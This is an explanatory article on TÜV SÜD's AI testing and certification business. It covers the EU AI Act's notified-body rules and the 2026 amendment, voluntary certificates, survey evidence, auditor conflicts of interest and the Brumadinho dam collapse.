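Three partners tested the programme: the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care). The TÜV-Verband called the pilot phase a success, but the article gives no results for any of the three. Hesse reports that lessons from the pilot will go into the final criteria, so the programme launched before its criteria were finished.

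It also presents the offer as joint, without a breakdown by company, so TÜV SÜD may sell all three options or only some. TÜV SÜD will have to decide what to do with its own mark for low-risk AI, since AI Core Check is meant for much the same systems.

### AI in medical devices

Some AI cannot be sold without an outside assessment. Medical software is the most established case, and TÜV SÜD has assessed it for years. German authorities designated the company as a notified body under the EU's Medical Device Regulation in May 2019, five years before the AI Act.

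The regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, and manufacturers of devices in those classes need a notified body. For a program that marks suspected strokes on brain scans, the notified body examines the maker's documents and quality system, as it would for an artificial hip. The documents must include clinical evidence that the program works. The same requirements apply whether programmers wrote the rules by hand or a neural network learned them from old scans.

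This check is stricter than any of the four voluntary certificates because the manufacturer has to produce evidence about patients. The notified body still relies largely on the manufacturer's own studies and does not normally repeat them.

The AI Act will add requirements specific to AI, such as rules on training data, automatic logs and human oversight. The notified body is to check these as part of the medical device assessment, so manufacturers will not need a separate procedure.

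### When the AI Act requires a notified body

High-risk systems fall into two main groups. Annex I of the Act lists product safety laws, including those for medical devices, lifts and toys. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The group determines who checks the system and when the duties begin.

| AI system | Example | Who checks it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
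| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Software that detects strokes on scans | A notified body, where the product law requires one | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, now in Annex I, Section B | A system that stops a robot arm when a person comes close | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires | By 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Software that identifies faces in a crowd | The provider, if it fully applies the harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
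| Other uses in Annex III | Software that screens job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised for a particular law. A company that follows them can presume it meets the legal requirements they cover. Until such standards exist for biometric systems, providers must have a notified body assess those systems. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

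For every other use in Annex III, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management system, its technical documentation and its development process against the Act, and then signs the declaration of conformity. This includes most high-risk police software that doesn't involve biometrics. A TÜV certificate for such software would go beyond what the law requires.

When TÜV SÜD announced its attestation, it told manufacturers that a notified body must verify the conformity of AI products in higher risk classes. That is too broad, because the stroke software and the recruitment software are both high-risk, but only the stroke software needs a notified body. The European Union's list of the AI systems for which it designates notified bodies confirms this, since biometric systems are the only Annex III uses on it. A recruitment software company that relied on TÜV SÜD's statement could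 pay for an assessment it doesn't need.

Some product laws in Annex I, such as the one on toys, also let manufacturers check their own products without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

### What changed in July 2026

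The amendment dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for Annex I products by a year. The European Union blamed the late standards and also the member states, which had been slow to set up their authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment.

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without certification under the Act. This exemption ends if the manufacturer significantly changes the design. Stroke software that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market without an AI Act assessment, although the medical device rules would still apply. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply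 by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the Act's requirements for products under those laws, so notified bodies may have fewer requirements to check.

Machinery no longer falls under the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which separately requires a notified body to assess some safety functions based on machine learning. TÜV SÜD is already designated under that regulation, so it could assess such machines without a designation under the AI Act.

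### Who may carry out the checks

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, has warned of a shortage of bodies designated under the AI Act. Its members would do much of this work, so they have an interest in quick designations, but the delays the EU has acknowledged make the warning credible. If too few bodies are ready in August 2028, manufacturers of medical AI will have to wait for a certificate they need before they can sell their products.

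A designation normally covers only one law, but an exception may ease the shortage. A notified body for medical devices, or for another product law in Section A, may also check the Act's requirements for high-risk AI in those products. It may do so only if the authorities examined certain points when they designated it, including its independence from manufacturers and whether it has enough staff who understand AI. The original AI Act of 2024 contained this exception. The European Union clarified it in the 2026 amendment, which also requires such bodies to apply for a designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

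How long the exception lasts is less clear. The amendment's preamble gives the notified bodies this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets only a deadline for the application and no end date for the power. If the 18-month limit applies, the exception will expire six months before the duties for medical devices begin, and the bodies will need their full designation by then.

Applying for designation under the AI Act should become easier for a group as broad as TÜV SÜD. A body with designations under several product laws now applies only once, and its AI Act designation then covers all of those laws.

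When TÜV SÜD launched the attestation in late 2025, it wrote that the procedures for designating notified bodies were still under way, and it claimed no designation under the AI Act. NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, lists designations under each law separately and would show whether TÜV SÜD has since received one. Entries under the Act will carry codes for the products or biometric systems a body may assess and for the AI techniques it is competent to judge.

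A designation could also bring work from the European Commission. The amendment makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the compulsory outside assessment of certain systems, such as a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly.

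## Why does TÜV SÜD say AI should be tested, and how well does its case hold up?

TÜV SÜD argues that AI is an upheaval on the scale of the steam engine, and that outside testing reduces its risks and helps companies sell it. It also argues that obeying the law is not enough to satisfy the public. Andreas Hauser and Martin Saerbeck of the company's digital unit in Singapore made most of these arguments, and both went on to run a company that sells software for vetting AI.

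### The steam engine comparison

Saerbeck expects AI to change the world as the steam engine did in the 19th century and data processing in the 20th. TÜV SÜD concludes that this makes AI "a case for TÜV SÜD" in *Even smart systems need to be controlled*, a page of its annual report for 2022. The company also wants to certify the quality of training data, since a model is only as good as the data it learns from.

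The first boiler inspectors found dangerous faults without a common standard, so the comparison answers the common objection that nobody can inspect AI until standards are agreed.

In other ways AI is a harder case. A boiler explosion was obvious, and inspectors could learn from it, but a recruitment program can wrongly reject older applicants for years without anyone noticing. A cracked boiler endangered one factory, whereas a faulty model update can reach every customer on the same day. Both differences make outside checks more valuable, but also mean an annual visit may come too late.

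### Trust as a business argument

Hauser made the commercial case in February 2023, when TÜV SÜD announced its partnership with IEEE. He said comprehensive quality management offered "the ideal conditions for successfully scaling AI applications". A hospital that cannot examine a supplier's model, for example, may put off buying it. If an outsider vouches for the supplier, the hospital has less reason to wait, and the supplier can sell to more hospitals.

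This argument claims both that testing makes AI safer and that it makes AI easier to sell, and each claim needs its own evidence. A certificate can win customers without changing the product much, and a thorough test can delay or stop a sale. Higher sales of certified products would therefore not show that those products fail less often.

A year later, before a Bosch conference in Berlin, Hauser said that "both society and regulations" increasingly required attention to ethics and sustainability, according to TÜV SÜD. A company that only meets its legal duties may still disappoint its customers. This argument has some merit, because the AI Act places few duties on most systems and lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own systems.

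Voluntary tests have their own weakness, however, because a manufacturer that fails one can keep quiet and still sell the product, which it could not do after failing a compulsory assessment. The public therefore hears about the passes but seldom about the failures.

### Does the AI Act refer to TÜV SÜD's framework?

In the same February 2023 announcement, Hauser said the AI Act "references" the requirements in the TÜV SÜD and IEEE framework. The Act was still a draft, and the announcement called it "upcoming". The final text, from 2024, mentions neither TÜV SÜD nor IEEE.

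Hauser may have meant that the Act and TÜV SÜD's framework cover the same topics, and they largely do. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act deal with risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, all of which TÜV SÜD's method also covers. But TÜV SÜD drew on the draft Act, not the reverse. The framework also goes further than the Act in places. Environmental sustainability is one of its six categories, while the Act leaves the environmental impact of AI systems mainly to voluntary codes of conduct.

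The wording matters to customers who hope to save work later, because the IEEE framework is not one of the Act's harmonised standards. In the Fraunhofer study *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues expected those standards to build on work by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), including ISO/IEC 42001. Companies could still use TÜV SÜD's framework to prepare, but Hauser credited it with a legal standing it did not have.

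### AI Procured and AIQURIS

TÜV SÜD has invested in the kind of testing it argues for. In January 2024 it launched AI Procured, a subscription-based company in Singapore that helps businesses vet AI before they buy it. The plan included a method for assessing AI products, tests of data, and monitoring after purchase, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *TÜV SÜD establishes AI Procured platform to qualify AI solutions* (2024). The assessments use the same six categories as TÜV SÜD's risk profile.

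TÜV SÜD and FutureLabs Ventures, an investment firm that builds companies with large corporations, provided €3.6 million and kept stakes. The sum is about a thousandth of TÜV SÜD's 2025 revenue, so this was a small investment for the group. Hauser became the venture's chief executive while he was head of TÜV SÜD's digital unit. Ishan Palit, then TÜV SÜD's chief operating officer, said the venture fitted the group's core business of testing, inspection and certification.

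In its launch announcement, TÜV SÜD made the EU AI Act sound more threatening than it was. The company warned buyers of fines of up to 7 percent of global turnover, but the Act reserves that maximum for banned practices such as social scoring. For most other breaches the limit is 3 percent, or €15 million if that is higher. It also said the European Commission had passed the Act in 2023. The Commission only proposes such laws, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted this one in 2024.

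AI Procured later changed its name to AIQURIS and raised seed funding, with TÜV SÜD as lead investor. TÜV SÜD announced that the company had by then finished a first basic version of its software. Saerbeck, the chief technology officer, said the software starts from a particular use of AI and works out which requirements the product and its vendor should meet. For a bank that wants a chatbot, this could mean a list of relevant standards and the evidence to request from each bidder. The announcement shows that TÜV SÜD still believed in the idea, but it names no customers and does not give the size of the investment, so it does not show whether buyers were interested.

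### What the public wants

The TÜV companies' main evidence of demand is a survey of 1,009 people aged 16 and over by the polling institute forsa. The TÜV-Verband commissioned the survey and used it in November 2026 to launch the joint certification programme. Hesse reports that 73 percent of respondents consider voluntary certificates and quality marks from independent bodies important. For safety checks, 55 percent trust independent testing organisations most, while 6 percent trust manufacturers most. Ninety percent see risks in AI that nobody can currently assess.

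The gap between 55 and 6 percent is far too wide to be sampling error, and it supports the claim that people want someone other than the manufacturer to do the checking. It is weaker evidence that they want the TÜV companies in particular, because many of the remaining respondents may prefer a public authority. Respondents could also call a certificate important without having to pay more for a certified product or wait longer for it.

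A survey from outside the TÜV companies had a similar result. Bitkom (2026), the trade association of Germany's digital industry, asked 1,003 people about their worries, and half chose the worry that AI has too few rules and controls. Bitkom's members include companies that would have to follow such rules, so it has little reason to exaggerate this concern. But people who want more control may be thinking of laws and public inspectors rather than a quality mark.

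Neither survey measures whether certificates make AI safer. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how often certified and uncertified systems fail in the same job, and TÜV SÜD cites no such comparison in its public case. The benefit to consumers is uncertain too. Baeva, Brunner and colleagues wrote in _Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher*innen?_ (2023) that there was too little research on what worries consumers about AI and how certificates could help them make decisions.

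### What would make a certificate useful?

Baeva and colleagues, a group from research, standards work and consumer protection, support voluntary certificates under certain conditions. They put forward eight theses, several of which bear directly on what TÜV SÜD sells:

- **Independent testers and minimum standards.** Companies that assess themselves may set the bar too low or choose convenient criteria.
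- **Tests of the product as well as the process.** In critical uses, a product test is indispensable.
- **A separate assessment for each kind of use.** A large language model has no fixed purpose, so a certificate for the model alone says little.
- **Monitoring and clear rules for re-certification.** A driver assistance system may fail to recognise a new type of car that came out after its test.
- **Published criteria and test methods.** Buyers and researchers need these to compare certificates.

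TÜV SÜD meets the first condition better than a manufacturer that designs its own label. Its risk profile starts from a particular use, as the theses require. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its own does not meet the second condition because it covers only the organisation. Holders of the AI Act attestation are difficult to compare because they may have met different requirements.

Baeva and colleagues also point to sustainability labels as a warning. In one study they cite, only 14 percent of the products labelled as sustainable in large German online shops had a credible label checked by a third party. Two thirds had a label that the manufacturer or retailer had invented. The same could happen with AI because, as Kutz and colleagues point out, providers of voluntary certificates can choose their own criteria. Kutz and colleagues list competing offers from the reinsurer Munich Re, from PwC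 with the testing company DEKRA, and from TÜV-IT. The joint TÜV programme could reduce the confusion, at least among the TÜV companies.

Before the Act became law, Kutz and colleagues interviewed eight experts from manufacturing, education, consultancies and business associations. The interviewees wanted measurements that show when a risk has been handled well enough for a system to be certified. They also wanted to know how long a certificate lasts and which software changes would invalidate it. They wanted certification to be affordable for small firms, to require no more than is technically necessary, and not to delay products because there are too few certifiers.

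Eight interviews are too few to show how common these wishes are, but they point to a problem in TÜV SÜD's business case. The cheapest assessment is a review of documents and procedures, but the measurements the interviewees wanted require testing the system itself. To keep its prices low, a certifier may have to leave out the test results that would make its certificate worth buying.

The interviewees also wanted insurers to be able to price AI risk. Siemens' *ISO 42001*, a catalogue page for TÜV SÜD's services, advertises that certification can help reduce liability insurance premiums, but gives no figures. Data on such discounts would be useful evidence, because an insurer loses money if it lowers premiums for certificates that don't reduce claims.

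### Compulsory tests for the most powerful models

On 21 September 2026 the TÜV-Verband went beyond voluntary certificates and called for compulsory tests of especially powerful AI models before release. Public authorities, or independent testing organisations acting on the state's behalf, could do the testing. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, cited recent security incidents as evidence of the danger. The association also asked for more resources for the EU's AI Office and for the AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin.

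*Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper by the TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab, adds detail to the plan, calling for European testing expertise and a binding international safety framework. According to *Frontier-KI*, an article in the IT management magazine *manage it*, testers would examine a model during development, before release and in operation. Specialists in fields such as energy and transport would then judge it under real conditions. For example, if a power company wanted an AI agent to help run its grid, someone who understands grids would have to examine that use as well as the model.

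This combination is sensible because a language model's risks depend so much on how it is used. It would also go well beyond current law. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but it does not require them to pass an outside test before release.

These are the association's demands, not TÜV SÜD's, although TÜV SÜD belongs to the association and part-owns the lab. Stenkamp is chief executive of TÜV Nord, a competitor of TÜV SÜD, as the TÜV-Verband noted when it elected him in June. Compulsory testing could still bring work to all the TÜV companies.

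The association openly lobbies for that role. In Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), it gives a high level of protection as its aim and stresses the contribution of independent testers and notified bodies. It also asked that bodies already designated under a product law not have to go through a second full designation for AI. The 2026 amendment partly met this request by allowing a single application. The lobbying may not have caused this, since the EU had its own reason to speed up designations.

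### Who pays the assessor?

Manufacturers pay TÜV SÜD and can usually go to a competitor next time, so an assessor who is too strict may lose the customer. The group is owned by an association and a foundation, which protects it from shareholders who want quick profits but doesn't remove the pressure to satisfy customers who want a certificate.

The way auditors are paid can change both their reports and the safety of what they inspect, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, studied environmental audits of factories. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the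 measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. German certifiers work under much closer supervision, so we can't infer much about TÜV SÜD from the size of the problem in Gujarat.

Accreditation is the main safeguard in Germany. A national body, the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle, checks whether certifiers are competent and impartial. For certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, the basic rules are in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1:

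- A certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems, which means helping a client to set one up or run it. The ban covers the certifier's whole legal entity and any company it controls.
- If a related company has advised the client, the recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying that client's system.
- A certifier may not market its work as linked to a consultancy's, or suggest that a certificate will be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant.
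- Training is allowed if the trainers stick to general information and do not design solutions for the client.

TÜV SÜD divides these activities among companies. For instance, TÜV SÜD Management Service certifies management systems, and TÜV SÜD Akademie runs courses. The two-year wait matters because these companies still belong to the same group.

Siemens advertises TÜV SÜD's work on ISO/IEC 42001 under the heading "Advisory & Certification". It also reports that Unique AG, a Swiss AI provider, implemented the standard "with TÜV SÜD". There is no conflict if TÜV SÜD only audited Unique, but if it helped to build the management system, the same company could not properly certify it. Siemens does not explain on the catalogue page who did what, or how TÜV SÜD keeps advice and certification apart. A customer should ask which company provides each service.

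AIQURIS raises a different problem because it can create demand for the certificates TÜV SÜD sells. A bank, for example, can use the software to find out which standards its suppliers should meet, and those suppliers may then seek certification. This would be true even if the software didn't favour TÜV SÜD over other certifiers. The ban on advising a certification client may not apply, since AIQURIS's customers are mainly buyers of AI and TÜV SÜD certifies the sellers.

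The AI Act also requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider whose system they assess, and it bars them from consultancy work that conflicts with their independence. These rules do not cover TÜV SÜD's voluntary services.

### The Brumadinho dam

The most serious doubts about TÜV SÜD's independence concern its work outside AI. On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

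The subsidiary's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for one type of sudden failure. A safety factor compares a slope's strength with the load on it, and at 1.0 the slope is about to give way. Outside experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but the engineers still signed. One of them had expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign if the dam did not pass, according to an email that investigators later found.

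In January 2023 a Brazilian federal court accepted charges of homicide and environmental crimes against 16 people, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and environmental charges against both companies. The court scheduled hearings from February 2026 to May 2027. Relatives of victims and the town of Brumadinho have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the regional court first heard the case in September 2021.

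TÜV SÜD has expressed sympathy for the victims but denies legal responsibility. It says that the declarations complied with Brazilian rules and that Vale, as the operator, was responsible for the dam.

The disaster at the group's Brazilian engineering subsidiary shows how much can depend on how an assessor judges a threshold while the client waits for a signature. AI assessors face the same difficulty with the AI Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy. But one disaster at a subsidiary does not show that the group's AI assessors are careless or biased.
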